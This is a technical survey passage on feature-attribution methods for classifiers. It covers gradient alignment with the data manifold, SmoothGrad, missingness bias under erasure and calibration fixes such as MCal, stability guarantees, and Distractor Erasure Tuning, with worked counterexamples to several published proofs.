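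$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

The proof takes the entries of $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$ on the distractor features to be the same, $d(x)$, for every class, because the distractor is independent of the label. The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side on those features is $d(x) - d(x) = 0$.

The proof infers from the distractor's independence of the label that the distractor entries of the gradient of $\log p(x \mid y)$ are the same for every class, but the definition is not enough to justify this step. It requires only that the distractor on its own be independent of the label. The gradient involves all the features together, so its distractor entries are the same for every class only if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal.

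The two-channel example violates this condition. Adding independent noise $e$ of variance 1 to the first channel gives the example a smooth density, with $x_1 = s + d + e$ and $x_2 = d$. The log density given the label contains the term $-(x_1 - x_2 - s)^2/2$. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 - x_2 - s$, which differs between the labels. The optimal log-odds are $2(x_1 - x_2)$, with gradient (2, −2), so half of the gradient is on the distractor channel.

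The proof for a fixed mask would hold if the distractor were fully independent of the signal, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose $x_1$ is distributed symmetrically around zero and the probability that the label is +1 is an increasing logistic function of $x_1$. Let $x_2$ be a noisy measurement of $|x_1|$. Then $x_2$ depends on the signal but adds no information about the label, and the optimal classifier ignores it.

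Masks that change from image to image cause a further problem, even without shared noise. In the ten-number version of BlockMNIST, the label (+1 or −1) appears in one of the first five positions and the rest are zero. With a little Gaussian noise on every number, the gradient of the optimal log-odds at (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is proportional to

$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 1,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0\right)$$

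If the label were −1, the most likely explanation of this input would be that noise had hidden a −1 at one of the empty positions. Lowering the value at an empty position makes this explanation more plausible. So even an optimal classifier shows some feature leakage, and half of the total absolute value of its gradient lies on positions without signal.

The theorem is best read as describing data in which the object always occupies the same pixels and the background adds no information about the class once the object is known.

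### ResNets from weak to excessive robustness

For the main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 using four methods: a gradient penalty, noise added to the training images, a penalty on output changes under noise, and adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the runs with ten random seeds. They estimated the tangent space using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They then perturbed test images by a fixed distance, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

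They also compared each network's gradient with the score obtained from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and subtracting the image from its denoised version gives it up to a constant factor. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes two pictures through an older image network and compares the internal activations. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of similarity.

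The results followed the same course for the different training methods, and Srinivas and colleagues divide it into three regimes.

| Regime | Output change off the manifold | Output change along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | larger than along it, but falling | roughly constant | high | low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | smaller than along it | roughly constant | still high | highest |
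| Excessive robustness | small | falling | falls steeply | falling |

Among published ResNet18s for ImageNet, the more robust models also had gradients more similar to the score. When Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, including some excessively robust ones, both accuracy and similarity eventually declined as robustness increased. They conclude that robustness benchmarks should separate perturbations on the data manifold from those off it, and that a network should not become more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier.

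As robustness increases, the classifiers first lose sensitivity off the data manifold, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy drops once they also lose sensitivity along the manifold. This order supports the argument about undirected penalties.

But the middle regime begins too early, because the experiment can count a network as off-manifold robust while nearly all of the network's squared gradient is off the manifold. Both perturbations in the experiment have the same length, while $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ add up the sensitivity over all directions, and 2,944 of the 3,072 directions are off the estimated manifold. When equally long small perturbations change the output equally, $\rho_2$ is therefore 2,944/3,072 = 0.96, which is also the average for a gradient pointing in a random direction. For $\rho_2$ to fall to 0.5, the off-manifold change would have to shrink to about a fifth of the on-manifold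 change.

Other measurements of standard networks gave similar results. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) compared attributions on five image datasets, including X-rays and eye scans. Adversarial training improved the alignment of attributions with the tangent space of the data manifold on all five, but networks could generalise well to new images without good alignment. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) used a different estimate of the manifold, taken from an image generator, and found that classifiers' loss gradients often pointed away from it. It also notes that even random vectors have some component along the tangent space, so the alignment of gradients should be compared with that of random vectors.

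### What similarity to the score can show

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy, since nobody has the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs. But the score includes the distractor. By the identity above, the gradient of the optimal classifier is a difference between scores, and the distractor can cancel only when one score is subtracted from the other.

An example with two independent pixels shows how much this matters. The object pixel has mean +1 or −1 depending on the label, the background pixel has mean 0, and both have variance 1. At the input (0.5, 2), the score of the positive class is (0.5, −2), because the image would be more probable with a less extreme background. The gradient of the optimal log-probability is (0.54, 0). A classifier whose gradient matched the score perfectly would put 80% of it on the background. Similarity to the score can therefore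 show that a gradient resembles natural images, which is a claim about the data manifold, but not that the gradient is confined to the signal.

A second problem is the choice of gradient. Srinivas and colleagues use gradients of the raw class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between these scores, so (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give 88% and 12%. Adding the same function of the image to every raw score would therefore change the gradients without changing any prediction.

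*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. It argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack used in training depends on the gradients. That may hold for the gradient of the loss, but adversarial training does not fully determine the raw scores, since adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the loss under attack unchanged too. The main CIFAR-10 comparison sums the raw gradients over all ten classes, and adding such a function can change this sum arbitrarily. A comparison for single classes gave the same qualitative result, but the same objection applies because it also uses raw scores.

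An attribution can resemble the score without being faithful to the classifier. For example, one could present the diffusion model's output as the explanation for any classifier, and it would match the score perfectly while containing no information about that classifier.

### A letter "A" beside the digit

One experiment avoids both the proxy and the estimated manifold. Srinivas and colleagues put a handwritten digit and a fixed letter "A" in each image, one above the other in random order, as in BlockMNIST. They trained one ResNet18 in the standard way and another adversarially, then compared how much the output changed when they added noise to only the digit or only the letter.

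The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for the robust network, whose gradients also looked perceptually aligned. The claim about robustness predicts both results for the robust network.

The letter is an easy distractor, though, because only its position varies. Adding noise to it therefore moves the image off both the data manifold and the signal manifold, as a change in $z$ does. A network could pass this test and still respond to a background that changes from image to image, like $b$. Replacing the "A" with a random letter in each image, and measuring the effect of swapping one letter for another, would test whether the network also ignores distractor changes that stay on the data manifold.

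### SmoothGrad as the gradient of another model

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input, often produces cleaner maps without any robust training. *SmoothGrad* (2017) motivates the method by observing that a network's derivatives can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. As an extreme example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the derivative over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1.

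*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, for a bounded model, the average is exactly the gradient of a different model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla \hat f_\sigma(x), \qquad \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. In practice, SmoothGrad uses a limited number of noisy copies and approximates the left-hand side.

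Randomized smoothing uses the same smoothed model $\hat f_\sigma$ to provably guarantee a constant prediction within some distance of the input. A SmoothGrad map shown to users of a deployed model $f$ is therefore faithful to the more robust $\hat f_\sigma$ rather than to $f$.

Kaur and colleagues tested whether such smoothed networks have perceptually aligned gradients. They trained a ResNet50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, then changed images step by step towards a chosen class, following the gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step. This produced recognisable features of that class, as it does with adversarially trained networks. More noise tended to produce a single coherent object, while less noise produced scattered parts of it. The network was not trained on adversarial examples, so the effect cannot be specific to adversarial training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be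 Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for the effect by deriving a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise.

Smoothing an already trained model by averaging over noisy copies of the input has a narrower effect than training it on noise. Averaging removes sensitivity that fluctuates from point to point, but a steady dependence on a distractor remains unless training removes it. For example, the model $2s + b$ has the gradient (2, 1) everywhere, so averaging leaves the gradient unchanged and the background $b$ keeps its score.

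### Training for aligned gradients

If aligned gradients amount to off-manifold robustness, training for them should make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training a network only on ordinary images, with a penalty on the angle between its gradient for each class and a target direction. The simplest target is $r - x$, which points from the current image $x$ to one fixed training image $r$ of the class. A second target replaces $r$ with the average image of the class. The most principled target is the difference between a diffusion model's score for the class and its score without a class, which by the identity above estimates the gradient of the optimal classifier.

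The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack | Attack per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Target: average image of the class | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Target: difference of scores | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
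| Adversarial, budget per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Stronger penalties made the gradients more recognisable and the classifiers more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the difference of scores outperformed adversarial training under a Euclidean attack, 66% to 46%.

The second row of the table is the most instructive for attributions. The target $r - x$ is nonzero wherever the two images differ, including in the background. A network whose gradient matches this target will therefore have nonzero gradients at many distractor pixels, yet training towards it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 47%. So this kind of robustness does not require a gradient confined to the signal. The better result for the score difference suggests that a more discriminative target helps, but that target also differs in other ways.

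### A recent test far from the data

Some later work takes the off-manifold account as settled. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to justify using robust networks when searching for realistic changes that would alter a prediction, but does not test the account.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They collected many such images and estimated how many dimensions the set fills. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the set filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets. But even for the most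 robust networks, the dimension generally remained far above that of real images, and the generated images resembled their class only in the few cases where it came close.

This result does not necessarily count against the idea that robust networks have found the manifold, because it concerns the set of inputs on which a network is confident, not the direction of its gradient. A classifier that depends only on $s$ has a gradient that lies entirely on the signal manifold. But its confidence does not depend on $b$ or $z$, so its set of confident inputs fills all three dimensions. For that set to be low-dimensional, a network must lose confidence as an image moves away from the data, which means responding to large off-manifold changes.

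Insensitivity near real images therefore cannot fully explain why following a robust network's gradient turns an image into a picture of a dog, because that process moves far from the starting image. An attribution for a real photograph requires only insensitivity near that photograph. The 90% threshold also weakens the comparison between networks. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, so the threshold selects images on which they are more confident than they usually are on real ones.

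## Erased inputs: how the fill value distorts attributions

Erasing part of an image means replacing it with something else, and a classifier may react to the replacement. Suppose a classifier gives a brain scan a probability of 0.9 for "tumour", and painting the healthy tissue grey lowers this to 0.3, although the tumour is still visible. The training data contained no half-grey scans, so training did not determine what the classifier should output for one.

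Removal-based attributions turn such drops into importance scores. In the example, the classifier outputs 0.1 whenever the tumour itself is grey. We can compare it with a classifier that reacts only to the tumour.

| Tumour | Healthy tissue | Output of the grey-sensitive classifier | Output of the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| visible | grey | 0.3 | 0.9 |
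| grey | visible | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| grey | grey | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the grey-sensitive classifier, occlusion gives the healthy tissue a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. SHAP averages over both orders of erasing the regions, which gives the healthy tissue (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 and the tumour 0.5. For the other classifier, both methods give the healthy tissue 0 and the tumour 0.8.

Missingness bias is the part of such a drop caused by the unfamiliar look of the erased input rather than by the loss of information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, cite Hase and colleagues (2021) among the earlier work on the problem and credit Jain and colleagues (2022) with a way to measure it. In their example, a vision transformer fine-tuned on brain scans predicted "tumor" from the full image but "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant tissue and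 left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across images even when the patches avoided the centre, where tumours are most likely.

The measure compares how often the model predicts each class on clean and on randomly erased images:

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of erased images it assigns to that class. If "tumour" falls from 50% of predictions to 10%, the measure is 0.37. The measure is zero if the shares stay the same, even if erasure changes some predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" and equally many from "tumour" to "healthy".

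More seriously, the measure also counts lost information. If 60% of scans show a tumour and the whole image is missing, the best possible classifier always predicts "tumour". The measure is then ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, although this classifier has no bias to correct.

### Changing the fill

One remedy is to use replacement values that look less strange. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, define the output for a subset $S$ of visible features as an average over fill values for the rest:

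$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\bar S} \sim q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

They compare three choices of the fill distribution $q$. A baseline fill always uses the same values, such as grey. The other two are those used in the versions of SHAP compared earlier. A marginal fill ignores the visible features, and a conditional fill takes them into account.

The choice of fill value matters for the earlier classifier, which ignores the background pixel $b$ except when $b$ is 0. A baseline fill of 0 makes $b$ look decisive, while a marginal fill uses only +1 and −1, so $b$ gets no importance.

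Marginal fills can still create impossible inputs. If two features always equal the label, replacing the second at random turns (+1, +1) into (+1, −1) half of the time. A conditional fill avoids this, but it can give importance to a feature the model ignores, as it did with body mass index in the mortality model.

For images, a generative model can approximate the conditional fill by painting in plausible content. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods are complex and can introduce artefacts. Even a perfect generative model could paint a tumour back in if the surrounding swelling made one likely, so erasing the tumour would barely change the output of the model being explained.

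Simpler substitutes may not help much. When Sridhar and colleagues filled patches with the average colour instead of black, their measure fell from 0.17 to 0.10 on one of three medical image datasets.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid fill values altogether. Their method, DFAX, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a dataset and group the examples by predicted class.
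2. For each feature, estimate how common the explained input's value is among examples with the same prediction.
3. Subtract how common that value is among all other examples.

DFAX was tested on ten datasets of tables, texts and images by masking or restoring features in order of their scores and tracking the probability of the predicted class. This probability should fall quickly when the top features are masked first (the deletion score, where lower is better) and rise quickly when they are restored first (the insertion score, where higher is better).

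| Method | Average deletion score | Average insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME, the best of the five existing methods on both scores | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | 0.58 |

In another test, they kept half of 314 genes in breast tumour data and replaced the rest with random values. The classifier's predictions stayed the same for 96% of cells when DFAX chose the genes and for 80% when DLIME did.

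These results are hard to interpret because both tests replace features with random values, which produces the unfamiliar inputs that DFAX was designed to avoid. Li and Ting reply that the tests alter only the inputs used for evaluation, not the data used to produce the explanation. But they also argue that a model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant to explaining the model, which would make the tests irrelevant too.

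DFAX also cannot show whether a model depends on a distractor. For the model $2s + b$, it gives $b$ a score of zero because $b = +1$ is equally common among positive and negative predictions.

### Training on erased inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with random features erased and the labels unchanged. With enough data, its output for a partly erased input should approach the probability of the label given the visible features. The model then treats a grey area only as missing information. The remove-and-retrain test described earlier also trains on erased inputs, but it needs new networks for each attribution method, while this approach uses the same model for all of them.

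*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to text using RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to predict words hidden by a mask token. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment classification uses complete texts, so the resulting classifier may behave unpredictably on masked ones. Masked fine-tuning also trains the classifier on masked texts. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs supported the claim that masked texts were now in-distribution for the model.

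The purpose was to make faithfulness measurable. If masking the words an attribution ranks highest lowers such a model's output, the drop should come from losing the words, not from the masks.

Sridhar and colleagues used a similar procedure as a point of comparison, fine-tuning models on inputs in which each feature had a 50% chance of being erased. The bias that remained by their measure varied a lot:

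| Data | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.0007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.027 |
| Images of breast tissue | 0.022 |
| Three tabular medical datasets | about 0.006 each |
| Two sets of medical exam questions | 0.17 and 0.15 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model than RoBERTa, answered the exam questions. The measure also counts lost information, and a question with half of its words missing is often unanswerable, so part of the effect that remained on these questions may be legitimate.

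Random erasure also hides informative features. Distractor Erasure Tuning, described in the next section, instead erases only the distractor during training.

### Correcting only the output

The method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, MCal, leaves the network's weights alone. It takes the raw class scores $z$ for an erased input and applies

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the network's own prediction on the clean input. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

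In the tumour example, the outputs 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and −2.20. Multiplying these by 3.25 and adding 4.95 gives 2.19 and −2.20, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The healthy tissue then scores zero under occlusion, and the tumour's score stays at 0.8.

This works only because the two erased images had different outputs before the correction. If greying the healthy tissue had also given 0.1, no correction of the output could distinguish the two cases. MCal is also limited when a classifier outputs a single log-odds value. Occlusion erases one patch at a time, so every erased image gets the same correction, which keeps the patches in the same order if the multiplier is positive. MCal can then shrink a misplaced score, but it cannot move it below a correct one.

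MCal reduced the measure from 0.17 to 0.009 on one of the three image datasets and from 0.10 to 0.00002 on one of the three tabular datasets. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often did better than retraining, and they conclude that missingness bias is often superficial.

The comparison favours MCal, however, because it used a separate correction for each share of erased features, whereas retraining used a single network for all shares. The paper acknowledges that a single correction usually did worse than retraining.

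It is less clear whether MCal improves explanations. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency after correction, meaning that the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the original confidence. But MCal is trained to preserve the original prediction on erased images, so sufficiency could improve even for a random ranking. A few selected scans give more direct evidence, because LIME gave less importance to patches at the image border after correction.

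### Which model the corrected scores describe

One objection to explaining a deployed classifier with a corrected or retrained one is that the two are different models. The objection applies most directly to retraining. In the earlier example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, with $x_1 = x_2 = s$. If training often erases $x_1$, the model has to learn to use $x_2$ as well, and a correct attribution changes from (1, 0) to something closer to (½, ½). The new scores may be accurate for the retrained model, but they would mislead anyone auditing the old one.

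The objection does not apply if people also deploy the retrained model. The RoBERTa results suggest that they can do this without losing performance, at least for text classification. Retraining does not help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

MCal is closer to the original network. For an erased input, its corrected output estimates how the original network would classify the complete image. If the network ignores a feature, erasing it leaves the raw scores unchanged, so a single correction gives that feature no credit. However, Sridhar and colleagues concede that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. They also report better accuracy on clean images, so some predictions on those images must have changed. Applying the correction only to erased inputs would avoid this.

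A different fill changes neither the model's weights nor its outputs, but it does change what the attribution measures. Grey fills show how the model reacts to grey, while conditional fills show what its output would probably be if only the visible features were known. DFAX depends least on the model itself, since two classifiers with the same predictions on the dataset get identical scores even if one of them fails on every grey patch.

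The uncorrected scores are right for some purposes. If real scanners sometimes produce images with blank areas, a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 is a fault in the classifier that its developers need to know about. But the score is not evidence that the healthy tissue contained information about the tumour.

### A bound from the model's smoothness

Lin and colleagues asked how much removal-based scores can change when the input changes slightly. Their answer depends on the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For SHAP and leave-one-out scores with a baseline or marginal fill, the first theorem in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives

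$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \|x - x'\|_2$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of scores and $d$ is the number of features. The proof has three steps:

1. Erased features get the same fill in both inputs, so only the visible ones differ. The output for any subset therefore changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$.
2. Each score is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount.
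3. The Euclidean length of a vector with $d$ entries is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its largest entry.

The bound can be loose. The linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ has $L = \sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$, so the theorem's upper bound on the change in scores is 13 when the input moves by a distance of 1. With a fixed baseline, the true maximum is 3.

For conditional fills, the constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the maximum size of the output and $M$ bounds how quickly the fill distribution can change with the visible features. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, $M$ is 5, which adds 10 to $L$ when the output is a probability. Conditional fills, the most realistic kind, therefore have the weakest guarantee under changes to the input.

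The order reverses when the model changes. Lin and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same scores with conditional fills. The scores can differ with grey fills, as they do for the two tumour classifiers. This explains an earlier finding they cite, that developers can modify a model to hide its use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, while conditional fills can reveal it.

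In experiments on wine quality data and MNIST, networks trained with stronger weight decay, which encourages a smaller $L$, had more stable Shapley values. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of these attributions in some sense reduces to the robustness of the model.

A model with a small $L$ can still have missingness bias, because erasing pixels is a large change to the image. Greying 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each moves the image a distance of 50, so the output of a model with $L = 0.012$ could drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

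### Random masking and its cost

A guarantee about erasure requires a model that is smooth with respect to the mask. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of how unstable an ordinary model can be. A vision transformer correctly classified an image of a goldfish with 99% confidence, and with 96% when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest. Restoring one more patch changed the prediction to axolotl, with 55% confidence.

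One way to smooth a classifier $h$ is to average its output over many randomly masked copies of the input. Each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise set to zero. Restoring one feature to the input can change the output only for the copies that keep it. These make up a share $\lambda$ of the total, and the output for each changes by at most 1, so restoring one feature can change the average by at most $\lambda$.

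If the two most probable classes differ by a gap $g$, the prediction can change only after the leading class has lost $g/2$ and the other has gained as much. It is therefore guaranteed to stay the same when up to

$$r = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

features are added to the explanation. The same formula, with the gap for the full image, covers the removal of features outside the explanation. With a gap of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1/8$, $r$ is 3.2, which covers three patches. Since the gap is at most 1, a guarantee for even one patch requires $\lambda$ to be ½ or less.

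The same limit also reduces accuracy, because it applies to the tumour as well as to the background. If a tumour occupies two patches and $\lambda = 1/8$, its presence can change the averaged output by at most 0.25. Those two patches alone cannot move the smoothed classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.9, however clearly they show the tumour.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on masked inputs to limit the loss of accuracy, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased, most of all for the convolutional ResNet50. They describe the loss as small, especially for transformers. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), Jin, Xue and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and stability severe. They found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least ½, largely preserves accuracy, but at that level the guarantee covers at most one feature.

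The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. Jin and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no smoothing. They add random sets of up to $r$ features to an explanation and measure how often the original model's prediction stays the same. With 150 random sets, the measured rate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence.

The stability rate measures instability without removing it, and because it is an average, it can stay high despite rare failures. In the goldfish image, 48 of the 64 patches were hidden. If only one of those 48 patches flips the prediction when restored, the stability rate for adding at most one patch is still 98%.

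## Distractor Erasure Tuning on digits, X-rays and faces

Erasing only the distractor during training, instead of random features, requires knowing where the distractor is, which is what the attribution is meant to find. Bhalla and colleagues proposed Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which alternates between finding masks with the current model and adjusting the model to tolerate them, looking for smaller masks each round. Two of their three datasets have known true masks, so the results provide direct evidence on whether erasure robustness helps an attribution find the signal.

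### Smallest masks on three pixels

DiET uses the binary mask defined at the start: the fewest pixels one must keep so that filling the rest from $Q$ changes the output by at most $\epsilon$. Consider images of three pixels, each +1 (white) or −1 (black). The first pixel, $s$, equals the label, and the other two, $b_1$ and $b_2$, are coin tosses. Two models output a probability for the positive class:

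- The robust model outputs 1 if $s$ is white, 0 if it is black and ½ if it is grey (0). It ignores the background.
- The fragile model gives the same outputs on images without grey, but outputs ½ as soon as any pixel is grey.

Both models are right on every image that can occur. The table shows what happens to the image (1, 1, −1) when the fill is grey.

| Pixels kept | Filled image | Fragile model | Robust model |
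|---|---|---|---|
| all | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| $s$ and $b_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | ½ | 1 |
| $s$ and $b_2$ | (1, 0, −1) | ½ | 1 |
| $s$ | (1, 0, 0) | ½ | 1 |
| $b_1$ and $b_2$ | (0, 1, −1) | ½ | ½ |
| none | (0, 0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the fragile model's smallest mask keeps all three pixels and the robust model's keeps only $s$.

A different fill shrinks the fragile model's mask. If each erased pixel becomes +1 or −1 at random, no grey ever appears, and keeping $s$ is enough. Bhalla and colleagues build their definition of robustness on this comparison. A model belongs to the $Q$-robust class if, of all possible fills, $Q$ gives it the smallest masks on average:

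$$Q = \arg\min_{Q'} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \| m(f, x, Q') \|_0$$

The fragile model is therefore not in the class for the grey fill. Bhalla's group fixes the fill and looks for a model that suits it, because finding the best fill for a given model would mean searching over all distributions, and for some fragile models no fill gives small masks.

### The recovery theorem

Their theorem concerns a Bayes optimal model in the $Q$-robust class. It states that the model's smallest masks with fill $Q$ are the true masks, provided the data have no redundant signal. A corollary adds that the masks of any model outside the class fail to match the truth, which would make robustness necessary. The proof sets the tolerance to zero and goes as follows:

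1. Take the distractors of other images as the ideal fill. A filled image is then one that could occur in the data, so a Bayes optimal model's output for it depends only on the signal.
2. The smallest mask with the ideal fill is therefore the true mask.
3. By definition, no fill gives a $Q$-robust model smaller masks than $Q$ does. So the masks with fill $Q$ must be the true masks too.

The first step assumes that every signal can occur with every distractor. Suppose the light in a photograph has strength $\ell$, either 1 or 2 at random. The object pixel is $x_1 = \ell s$, where $s = \pm 1$ is the label, and the background pixel is $x_2 = \ell$. The sign of $x_1$ gives the label and $x_2$ is independent of it, so the true mask keeps only $x_1$. But replacing $x_2$ with the background of another image often produces an impossible image such as (2, 1), where a Bayes-optimal model can output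 anything. If the model outputs ½ there, its smallest mask keeps both pixels even with the ideal fill. Independence between signal and distractor would exclude this case, but the weaker condition that all combinations can occur is enough.

The third step fails even on the three-pixel images. If the fill paints every erased pixel white, a positive image can lose all its pixels, because the robust model outputs 1 for an all-white image. In negative images, the mask must still keep $s$. If the classes are equally common, the masks keep half a pixel on average, and no fill can lower this average, because no single fill can match both classes.

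So the robust model belongs to the class for the white fill, yet its masks for positive images are empty, which contradicts the theorem. The corollary also fails. White gives smaller masks than grey, so the robust model is not in the class for the grey fill, but its grey masks are exactly right. The proof equates the smallest mask over all fills with the true mask, but the two differ when a fill resembles one of the classes.

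A weaker statement still holds without the $Q$-robust class or Bayes optimality. Suppose that erasing the whole distractor changes the output by at most $\epsilon$, and that every mask that leaves out part of the signal changes it by more than $\epsilon$. Then the smallest mask that keeps the change within $\epsilon$ is the true one. The first condition is also necessary, since otherwise the true mask itself would exceed the tolerance. That condition is ordinary erasure robustness, which can be measured from the model's outputs. The argument covers only this kind of mask and does not show that gradients or other scores need erasure robustness.

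The second condition rarely holds for images, because erasing one pixel of a digit hardly changes a good classifier's output. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output a small mask along with each prediction. On MNIST, the masks kept 0.65% of the pixels (about five of 784) when random values filled the rest, and the predicted class stayed the same for 99% of images. When zeros filled the rest, the masks kept 24%. The size of the smallest mask thus depends heavily on the fill, and the mask can be much smaller than the object.

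The smallest mask is also hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding it for a ReLU network is NP-complete when the fill is fixed. Even getting close to its size is intractable in the worst case. Practical methods can therefore only approximate the smallest mask.

### How the tuning works

Bhalla and colleagues start from a trained classifier $f_b$ and tune a copy of it, $f_v$. Let $\tilde x$ be the image $x$ after a fill from $Q$ has replaced the pixels outside the mask. The loss for the masks is

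$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|m(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f_v(x) - f_v(\tilde x)\|_1 \Big]$$

The first term replaces the count of kept pixels with a sum, so that mask values can lie between 0 and 1 and gradient descent can adjust them. The second keeps the output for the masked image close to the output for the full one. The loss for the model is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|f_v(x) - f_v(\tilde x)\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1 \Big]$$

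Its first term makes the model tolerate the masks, and its second ties the tuned model to the original on complete images. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 1 in the experiments. The procedure is:

1. Copy the original model and set every mask value to 1, so that nothing is missing.
2. Hold the model fixed and adjust each image's mask until the mask loss stops falling.
3. Round the mask values to 0 or 1, keeping a share of the image that a schedule prescribes.
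4. Hold the masks fixed and adjust the model until its loss stops falling.
5. Return to step 2 with a smaller share, for a set number of rounds.

The schedule is gradual because rounding to the final size at once would make the optimisation unstable. Bhalla and co-workers borrow this approach from methods that remove weights from a network a few at a time.

Each mask value covers a square block of pixels, which makes the masks easier to read. Blocks 8 pixels wide worked best in a comparison on digits and faces, while larger blocks covered up informative pixels.

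The tuning needs images but no labels, because the original model's outputs serve as targets. In one test, Bhalla and colleagues tuned a digit classifier on 1,500 unlabelled images instead of its 8,835 training images. They then masked the least important pixels of new images and measured accuracy.

| Share of pixels masked | Tuned on the training images | Tuned on 1,500 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
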